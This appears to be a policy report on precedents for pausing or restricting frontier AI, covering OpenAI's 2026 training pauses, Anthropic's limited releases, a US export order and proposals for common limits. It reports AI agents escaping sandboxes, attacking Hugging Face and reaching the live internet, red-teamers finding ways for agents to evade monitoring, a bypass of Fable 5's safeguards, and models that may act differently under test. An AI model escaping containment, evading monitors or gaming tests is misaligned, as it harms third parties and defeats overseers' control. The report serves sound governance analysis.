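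The objection about China is harder to answer. If American laboratories stop and Chinese ones continue, a government that Americans trust less may still build the dangerous model. Worry about competitiveness already helped cut the review period in Trump's June order from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Amodei rejects a pause partly because of the same concern. He proposes slowing down while the United States keeps its chip export controls and seeks a safety agreement with China.

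Whether that works depends on the size of the American lead. Two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, unless Chinese laboratories also slowed down or depended on copying American advances. A power to block only releases gives up less of the lead because the laboratory can keep training, but for the same reason it does less to reduce the danger. A power to stop one model after alarming tests is easier to defend than a general slowdown, because a laboratory that has lost control of its model has gained little advantage over China.

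A government could also use this power to punish a company it dislikes. In February 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the Brennan Center, a federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power. Some suspected that the feud also played a part in the June export order, but the administration's allies denied it. These episodes are a reason to draft any new law carefully, but they also show that the government can hurt a laboratory without one. A statute could at least require the government to publish its reasons and grant a prompt hearing. After the June order, Anthropic asked for a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic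 to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

A regulator also needs people who can evaluate a model. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of three agencies responsible for the testing under Trump's June order, had lost a third of its staff, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. Under the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, independent organisations would do the testing, so the government would need fewer experts. It would still need some, because officials would have to decide how to respond to a worrying result.

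That decision will depend on the trigger for a shutdown. Bureau of AI criticizes the emergency proposals for leaving unclear what evidence would justify one. Anthropic's October draft was more exact, setting thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, but it also required the risk to be imminent. That requirement is reasonable for California's DMV, because a faulty car may hit someone the same day. A model in training may be weeks or months from hurting anyone, so requiring imminence would let the government act only when the laboratory was about to release the model or the model was about to escape on its own.

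## Pauses and limited releases of frontier models

In 2026 OpenAI stopped part of its frontier training twice, and Anthropic kept a new class of model off general sale for about two months. No regulator ordered these restrictions. Each company decided what to restrict, for how long, and how much to tell outsiders.

### OpenAI's first pause

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that AI agents it was testing had escaped their sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment meant to contain them, and were attacking the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Soon afterwards, OpenAI found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in the company's safety rules. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

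*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) gives both developments as the company's reasons for slowing down. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI halted research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success, on the latest models it meant to release. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July, so it was over before the post appeared. At the time of the post, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, with no restart date, until smaller runs produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended.

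Before restarting, OpenAI isolated its research systems more strictly from the internet and extended its automated monitoring. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The monitoring uses roughly 20 additional units of computing for every 100 used to run the monitored models.

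OpenAI did not name the people who decided on the pause. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the safety rules that define the Critical level, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework already required safeguards during the development of any Critical model, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it, so the restrictions on Astra partly fulfilled an existing commitment. But OpenAI was rewriting the framework that month, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

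OpenAI had already tried a smaller pause. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how it suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the day it discovered the attack on Hugging Face.

### The second pause

On 20 September another OpenAI agent, which was training on search tasks with a stored copy of the web, found a way to reach the live internet and sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and later decided to "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, a wider halt than the first (quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). Inference means running a trained model.

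It was also shorter. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the escape. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the company decided on 25 September to halt development, so the wider pause may have lasted only six days.

OpenAI made restarting conditional on confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November.

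Three days before the restart, OpenAI also published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. In it, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases, of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star". OpenAI was therefore about to resume its most advanced training without the full safety cases it thought such training ultimately needed.

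| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Attack on Hugging Face; early evidence about Astra | An agent's access to the live internet |
| Scope | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release; some other research | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks; longer for Astra work and the largest run | 11 days for the affected run, perhaps six for the rest |
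| Who decided | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Main changes | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring | No live internet in frontier training, more attacks on its own defences |
| When the public learned of the restart | 18 August, after the event | 23 October, three weeks after the event |

The second escape came about a month after OpenAI announced its improvements, and Kahn reasonably concluded that they had been insufficient. Waymo's return to closed freeway lanes followed the same pattern. But the September incident was much less serious than the July one, and OpenAI responded with a broader halt. It also told reporters that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged.

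### What outsiders could check

OpenAI is the only source for most of these facts. Outsiders can check whether ChatGPT is available in Italy or whether robotaxis are driving in San Francisco, but they cannot see whether a laboratory has stopped a training run.

Outsiders can sometimes see the damage. The research group Transluce said it had evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI did not reply when Kahn asked about it. If Transluce is right, there was at least one other incident that weekend besides the one OpenAI disclosed.

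The best independent evidence is *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which the evaluation group METR published in October. Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the monitoring with deep access to OpenAI's systems. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it. They also found that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the tests began. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's August statement that its monitoring had been "especially focused" on work that included those runs.

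METR assessed the system as it stood on 21 July, so its findings do not show that the later repairs failed. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* could easily give the impression that they did, because it reports the vulnerabilities alongside the October restart. Neither that article nor OpenAI's August post mentions any outside approval for resuming training.

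OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* reports that the company admitted its first "embedded" assessors in mid-November, from METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Chief executive Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even limited access would help with the next pause, because an on-site assessor could confirm that the work had stopped.

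### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted who could use a model rather than how it was trained. In April 2026, it offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to help them secure their own software. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with that release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

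The delay gave defenders about two months to look for flaws before the public had a comparable model, and it gave Anthropic the same time to prepare safeguards. Whether defenders needed that time depends on how dangerous the model was. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research group Epoch AI, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear.

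That result supports Anthropic's caution more than it supports the programme. A model that turns known flaws into working attacks helps attackers, so there was good reason not to sell it to everyone at once. Defenders mostly need to find flaws so they can repair them, and the evidence of an advantage there was weaker, although a working attack can still help them decide which repairs are urgent. Epoch's estimate also suggests a limit to what any such delay can achieve, since other developers on the usual trend would catch up in about seven months.

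### How the restrictions compare with earlier ones

The laboratories did fairly well on proportionality, the European Commission's first test. OpenAI let smaller training runs continue during its first slowdown and prioritized safety research when it moved work to the more secure systems. Anthropic's limited release was less restrictive than withholding the model from everyone. OpenAI also reviewed its decisions as evidence arrived. Its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, reported that further tests had confirmed that the model had reached the Critical level and would need stronger safeguards.

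The companies did worse at treating similar cases consistently. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar escapes in their own testing. The UK's AI Security Institute had also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by models during cybersecurity tests. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and most of the rest involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. Yet Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The institute's count is a reason to doubt that claim, although it cannot show which model is more dangerous unless both faced the same tests. A regulator could have asked both companies the same questions.

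OpenAI also did not publish a cost-benefit analysis. It reported the computing cost of its monitoring and wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it did not quantify the delays or the harm it hoped to avoid.

OpenAI's pauses were closer in form to a regulator's suspension than to the 2020 halts on sales to police. After an incident, the company stopped the activity involved and made the restart depend on a repair. This condition was stricter than most of those the Garante set for ChatGPT. As in the 2020 halts, however, the company kept control of the decision. OpenAI set the condition, produced the evidence and judged whether it was good enough, whereas Cruise could not decide for itself when its taxis would return.

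The pauses also had an advantage over the 2020 halts. Police could replace Amazon's face matching with another vendor's, but when OpenAI stops running agents it cannot contain, those agents cannot attack anyone, whatever its competitors do. A pause can therefore prevent a company's own accidents, but it does much less to reduce the risk that someone else will build a dangerous model first.

### Anthropic's dropped commitments

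Promises to halt development were once standard in laboratories' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists a commitment to stop if dangerous capabilities appear before the developer has suitable protections as one of the shared elements. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that the world could become less safe if one developer stopped while others with weaker protections continued.

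This argument about competition is serious, since a careful laboratory that falls behind loses influence over how others build AI, but it is a much weaker reason to keep running a system that has just escaped. A company could promise to pause after its own containment fails without promising to stop whenever a model becomes more capable. OpenAI's conduct in September shows that such a pause can be short.

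Critics of Anthropic objected to the change again in November. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

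The signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they are unlikely to have agreed on what Anthropic should do instead. In accusing Anthropic of inconsistency, they also overlooked that a company might sincerely want a rule for everyone and refuse to follow it alone. But the February decision confirms an old worry about voluntary restraint. Anthropic removed its promise to pause because keeping it might have put the company at a disadvantage, and such a promise is only useful when that is the case.

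### Proposals for a common limit

If no laboratory wants to stop alone, the obvious remedy is for all of them to agree on when to stop. On 28 July, a week after OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but did not call for an immediate halt. Axios described "pacing" as the milder term that all the frontier companies had settled on, and observed in August that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

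By late September, the heads of both companies had called for a slowdown. President Trump replied that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", Condon reported.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the strong form of the precautionary principle does. The proposal leaves open where the first limit would fall and what evidence a developer would need to pass it.

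OpenAI suggested using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Lower scores are better. Perplexity is precise and takes little compute to measure, and a laboratory can track it during training, before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

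Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's scores four days later and offered to collaborate, but he thought perplexity was a poor basis for a limit. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most troubling because a model can become much better at long tasks through reinforcement learning without predicting ordinary text any better. A cap on perplexity could therefore shift effort into the kind of training that OpenAI had twice had to pause.

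OpenAI proposes to use other tests alongside perplexity, which would help. But with any measure, rivals would also need to trust each other's results on models that nobody outside the developer has seen. The closest thing to an independent check is OpenAI's embedded assessors, which were announced only two weeks before the proposal.

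## How far the precedents carry over to frontier models

People who want to slow frontier AI and people who don't can both find support in the earlier cases. Italy took ChatGPT offline at once, for example, but some Italians kept using it through VPNs. A sceptic might also doubt that a dispute over age checks is very relevant to a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

### The argument that stopping AI is practicable

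1. Authorities have stopped AI systems within days.
2. These stops cost little.
3. The authorities could reverse them.
4. Frontier models are similar enough for the same to be true of them.
5. Precaution toward frontier models is therefore practicable.

There is good evidence that authorities can get results quickly. The Italian, Irish and Californian authorities all did so almost immediately once they acted, and the US government has done the same with a frontier model. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received the export-control order at 5:21 pm on 12 June, three days after the launch. It switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that night.

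Italy's block probably reduced programmers' output by a few percent at most, but the Fable 5 order affected a model that Anthropic says it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Security leaders at Nvidia, Adobe and other companies asked the government to lift the restrictions because they were hampering defensive work, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

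The order may also have prevented very little harm. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same code, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has an interest in this result, but if it is right, the order restricted a capability that other models still offered. In WashU Olin's *A cautionary tale* (2023), Jeremy Bertomeu, who studied the Italian ban's effect on investors, criticised regulators for skipping cost-benefit analysis and public input. Public consultation is unrealistic before an urgent order, but the Commerce Department could have checked whether weaker models could do the same thing.

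The main drawback of a halt of several years would be the delay in AI's benefits. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith roughly estimates when such a delay would be worthwhile. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the annual risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1 percent. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight we give future generations. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve that reduction each year for some years, though perhaps not for decades. The calculation assumes that everyone stops and that researchers use the time well.

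Most of the chatbot suspensions were reversed, but Cruise's taxis never came back. Lost experience can also make a restriction hard to undo. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, a review by the research group AI Impacts, describes how regulation and public opposition reduced the building of nuclear plants from about 1970. With fewer plants to learn from, the industry made slower progress in building them cheaply and safely. Limits on releasing frontier models could similarly slow their development, which some people would consider a drawback and others the purpose of the limits.

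The best reply to the practicability argument is that frontier development differs from the activities that authorities have stopped. Nearly all the restrictions withdrew a finished product from users or kept it from them. Among the exceptions, Ireland's regulator removed one source of training data, and OpenAI paused its own training for days or weeks. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that a short domestic pause could take advantage of the fact that frontier work is concentrated in the United States, but that a longer halt would need global enforcement. The cases are therefore good evidence that a government can withdraw a model its developer still hosts, some evidence that a pause of a few weeks is feasible, and almost no evidence about a halt lasting years.

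### The argument that restrictions fail

1. Restrictions on AI leak.
2. Governments and companies reverse them.
3. The restricted activity moves elsewhere.
4. A restriction with these weaknesses fails.
5. Precaution toward frontier models would therefore fail.

There are examples of each weakness. Austin's police had a suburban force run face searches for them, New Orleans repealed its ban, and Uber moved its test cars from California to Arizona. Italy acted alone against ChatGPT. *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* (Pollicino and De Gregorio, 2023) identified the lack of European coordination as one of the main questions the case raised.

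An older case had all three weaknesses. England used bans to try to keep its industrial technology at home, but between the 1780s and the 1840s people frequently smuggled out machines and blueprints, and skilled workers left too. By the 1840s the bans seemed futile, and England repealed them. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), which describes this case, concludes that regulation may delay AI's economic effects but that there is no compelling reason to expect a delay of several decades.

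Some restrictions have lasted or worked despite leaks. Amazon still has its police moratorium, and Detroit's police ran far fewer face searches under stricter rules. The argument is weak where it infers that a restriction fails because it leaks. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, criticises the habit of assuming that a delay is worthless unless it can last forever.

How much it matters that a ban misses one laboratory depends on the kind of danger. If ten laboratories each have an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophic accident in a given year, the chance of at least one accident is about 9.6 percent, and stopping nine of them reduces it to 1 percent. But if the catastrophe happens as soon as anyone builds a model above a certain level of ability, and the laboratory that keeps going is already in the lead, stopping the other nine may gain no time.

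Frontier training is also harder to move than a face search, which a police officer can run as a favour for a colleague in the next town. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, and most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

This advantage may not last. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 1,200 in four years. At the fastest, it would need fewer than 30 in two years. A restriction on large training runs would therefore become less effective each year unless the authorities lowered the threshold or also restricted research into efficiency.

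Defenders of restraint reply that societies have held back valuable technologies before. Grace lists human cloning, geoengineering and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators banned human trials of those vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s. The list is informed guesswork, and the vaccine example also shows how much harm a restriction can do.

Verfassungsblog's essay *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people had often thought a technology inevitable before its developers delayed or abandoned it. States gave up most of the 30 or more nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. But the essay concedes that some conditions that made restraint easier are weak or absent in AI. Several abandoned technologies needed long, uncertain development before they could bring any benefit, with no profitable product along the way, whereas a frontier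 laboratory can sell each model while it works on the next.

Rivalry between countries is the hardest problem. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses invented numbers to show why each side won't necessarily race regardless of what the other does, though many people assume it will. The table gives his numbers for the risk of human extinction.

| | Rival races | Rival holds back |
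|---|---|---|
| You race | 50% if you finish first, 60% if the rival does | 50% |
| You hold back | 60% | 10% |

If the rival is racing, you have a reason to race too, because finishing first lowers the risk. If the rival holds back, racing raises the risk by 40 percentage points, so you would probably rather hold back as well. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. An agreement can hold if each side believes the other is keeping it, but a government that doubts the danger might race anyway. Police forces and facial recognition vendors faced no such choice, because continuing to use or sell the software did not threaten their own survival.

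### The argument that narrow cases are not precedents

1. Authorities acted after visible incidents.
2. The harms were narrow.
3. A frontier model could cause a catastrophe without a smaller incident first.
4. The cases are therefore not precedents for acting against a catastrophe in advance.

The claim that restrictions follow incidents is mostly right. A false arrest preceded San Francisco's ban, a crash preceded Cruise's suspension, and OpenAI paused training after its agents attacked another company. But Oakland banned software its police did not have, Meta paused its training before it began, and California took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways before they had hurt anyone there. *Generative AI needs more than a light touch*, by the legal scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2023), called Italy's action against ChatGPT a "landmark precautionary order", but it is an imperfect example of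 precaution because the Garante relied largely on breaches it believed were already happening.

The claim that the harms were narrow is harder to dispute. Fortune (2023) reported that in the week of the ChatGPT order, Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and others published an open letter asking laboratories to pause developing next-generation models for at least six months. The Garante could act on the narrower harm, but no authority had the power to impose the pause, and the laboratories did not agree to one.

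Restrictions on general-purpose models are also harder to target. Canada's privacy commissioner said in 2019 that a ban or moratorium was more likely to make sense for specific uses of facial recognition than for the technology itself (openparliament.ca). In a frontier model, the ability to repair software may be nearly the same as the ability to attack it. Anthropic tries to separate the two with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block suspicious requests, but it deliberately blocks many harmless requests too.

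Critics of the precautionary principle accept an exception for catastrophes. ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019) argues that most innovations carry modest, reversible risks, so governments should wait for problems to arise and then write targeted rules. It cites proposed bans on facial recognition and driverless cars as examples of bad policy. But it accepts the principle for nuclear power, because the result of a mistake "can be catastrophic".

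ITIF did not think AI belonged in the same category, and dismissed Musk's warnings as nonsense. Its disagreement with Grace is therefore largely about the facts. ITIF published its paper seven years before OpenAI's agents escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face. Loss of control is no longer a purely speculative concern, though the attack does not show that a catastrophe is likely.

Even if the cases are poor precedents for acting in advance, they show what can go wrong when governments wait for an incident. The AI Impacts review found that opponents of nuclear power still cite the Fukushima disaster, and that much of the public took Chernobyl as a reason to abolish nuclear power rather than to build safer reactors. Similarly, San Francisco responded to a licence-plate reader's mistake by banning facial recognition, a different technology. A government that writes its first strict AI law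 in the weeks after a disaster may also choose the wrong target. So although the lack of a precedent for acting in advance suggests that governments will act late, it doesn't justify waiting.

### Differences that matter

| | Police facial recognition | ChatGPT in Italy | Driverless taxis | Frontier model inside a laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is harm visible before it is irreversible? | Often not, since police reports rarely mention searches | Partly | Usually, through crashes and near misses | Only if the laboratory's monitoring works |
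| Is it enough to stop one operator? | No, police can use another vendor | Yes, for that service's own breaches | Yes, for that company's faults | Yes for its own accidents, no for a race |
| What does the operator need that a regulator controls? | Public money | Access to the Italian market | Public roads | Little, unless governments control the use of chips |
| Can anyone recall the system? | Police can stop using it | OpenAI could withdraw the service | Yes | Only while the laboratory controls every copy |
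| Can a test show that the fault is gone? | For accuracy, but not for tracking | Yes, for age checks | Yes, with enough driving | For some known faults |

The most important difference is whether a model can be recalled. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 within hours because users reached it through servers that Anthropic or its partners controlled. No order can switch off a model in this way once its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, have been stolen or published. According to Barnett, the weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and a frontier model can run on only a few chips. Even a government that deleted every copy might be unable to prove to a rival that it had done so.

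Barnett thinks governments should prevent the training of catastrophically dangerous models rather than try to contain them later. *The Closing Window* classes failures of chip monitoring as reversible, losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and developing a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett recommends acting early because people may not recognise the point of no return when it comes.

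This reasoning is sound for models that are that dangerous. But Barnett's category also includes models that could substantially help develop a dangerous successor, or that someone could modify to do so. It could therefore cover systems that are very useful for ordinary purposes, and the case for stopping one of them depends on how likely it is to lead to a more dangerous one.

Chips could give regulators something like the control California has over its roads. In the regime Barnett describes, governments would move large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track newly made chips and forbid training runs above a set size. A handful of factories make almost all the most advanced chips, so new ones would be fairly easy to track. Smuggled chips and those in military data centres would be harder to track. California can inspect its own roads, but each government would also need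 to show its rivals that it was not hiding chips.

Testing becomes harder as the feared harm becomes rarer and more severe. If officials had tried 300 prompts on Grok without a failure, they could have been fairly confident that its safeguards failed less than once in 100 prompts. Showing with the same confidence that they failed less than once in a million would take about three million prompts without a failure. Neither result would reveal much about a model that can detect a test and behave differently outside it. Driverless cars also fail rarely, but they do not change their behaviour to pass a test.

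A regulator can still test whether a known fault has been fixed. Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a classifier that blocked the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Government researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, judged them extremely strong. Anthropic doubts that any developer can currently build safeguards that nobody could ever bypass, so a condition requiring them would have been impossible to meet.

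Governments would face the same difficulty in deciding when to relax an international limit. Finke (2026) explains in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the conditions that best capture the danger are usually the hardest to verify. A date is easy to check but doesn't show whether models are safe. An expert judgment that a new method keeps models under control would be more relevant, but governments could argue over it for years. Companies would also have a strong incentive to meet the wording of any condition without reducing the danger.

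### Which cases are missing

The record of restrictions mostly leaves out cases where people wanted to stop an AI system but lacked the power, so it makes stopping AI look easier than it is. Suppose 20 officials want to stop a system, only five have the legal power to do so, and all five use it within a week. Someone who studies only the suspensions will find five quick ones and will not see the other 15 officials, who could do nothing.

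Some failed attempts are documented. ITIF mentions a taxi industry group that asked New York to ban driverless cars for 50 years, and a Minnesota bill to ban them until proven safe. Neither became law. In early 2020, a draft European Commission paper discussed a temporary ban on facial recognition of perhaps five years, according to Mind Matters' *EU Mulls Five-Year Ban on Facial Recognition* (2020). The EU never adopted it and later chose narrower limits on police use. A fair estimate of how often AI restrictions succeed would have to count proposals like these and the 2023 letter.

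Including other missing cases would make restraint look more effective. A company may drop a product because its lawyers expect trouble, without announcing the product or the decision. *Paths Untaken* makes the same point about technology in general, since weapons that states built are better remembered than those they considered and abandoned. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked, when its developers gave it up because of the risk.

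Collections of successful restraint also have a selection problem. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of harm to others. Such a search can show that restraint is possible, but not how common it is. In its own review, AI Impacts also questions how strongly anyone was tempted in its three cases, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to the companies that held back. Frontier laboratories expect to keep a large share of the gains, so their temptation is probably stronger.

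The bias affects the practicability argument most. The cases support the claim that an authority with a clear power and a cooperative or vulnerable company can act fast. They don't show how often authorities have such a power, and for frontier training they mostly don't. The known leaks are also a biased sample. Reporters found the face searches in San Francisco and Austin partly because the police left records, so a similar evasion inside a laboratory might stay hidden.

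### Design features the cases favour

- Regulators need a restriction smaller than a total shutdown. California had one when it took Waymo's driverless cars off freeways but left its taxi service running. For a frontier model, a regulator could restrict internet access, a dangerous capability or automated research before it stopped everything.

- Someone other than the company should test the repair before the system returns. The Garante let Replika back on Luka's word and later found that children could easily get around the age checks. Fable 5's return was better in this respect, because government researchers tested the new safeguards.

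- The authority should keep some leverage until the company has met the last condition. OpenAI mishandled the information campaign that was due only after ChatGPT had returned to Italy. A laboratory could regain access to its model in stages, as Anthropic did when the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 four days before it lifted the controls.

- A restriction needs an attainable way to end. The Garante gave DeepSeek no lifting conditions, and the company had little reason to comply. When San Francisco banned facial recognition, The Washington Post's *San Francisco action on facial-recognition technology goes too far* (2019) argued for a moratorium instead. Reboul, Rowe and Solomun (2020), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Briefing 2*, proposed technical, social, policy and legal conditions for lifting one in Canada. This is more complete than an accuracy test, but each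 added condition makes the halt harder to end. Carlsmith warns against demanding formal proof of safety from frontier developers, because the benefits of further delay may fall below its costs long before anyone has such a proof.

- If nobody can write good conditions at the start, the authority should set a deadline for writing them. Amazon's one-year moratorium set only an end date, which arrived with no federal rules in place. Finke found that none of the arms-control and environmental treaties in his survey specified when the whole treaty should end because it had achieved its purpose. He recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation works out when development could safely continue.

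- An urgent order should come with reasons that the company can test. In the Fable 5 case, the Commerce Department gave no details of its concern in its letter, so Anthropic had to work out what the government believed. There was also no agreed scale for how serious a bypass is. Anthropic has since proposed judging each one by how much ability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. Regulators should not leave such a scale entirely to the companies it would restrain.

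- The rules must cover use through other people. Microsoft's ban on use "by or for" American police departments addresses a gap that Austin's police exploited. A limit on a frontier laboratory would need to cover contractors, foreign subsidiaries and rented data centres.

- Concealment should cost a company more than an honest report. The contrast between Cruise, which lost its permits, and Waymo, which kept most of its service, points companies in that direction. This matters even more for frontier models, because a laboratory's own staff may be the only people who see the first warning.
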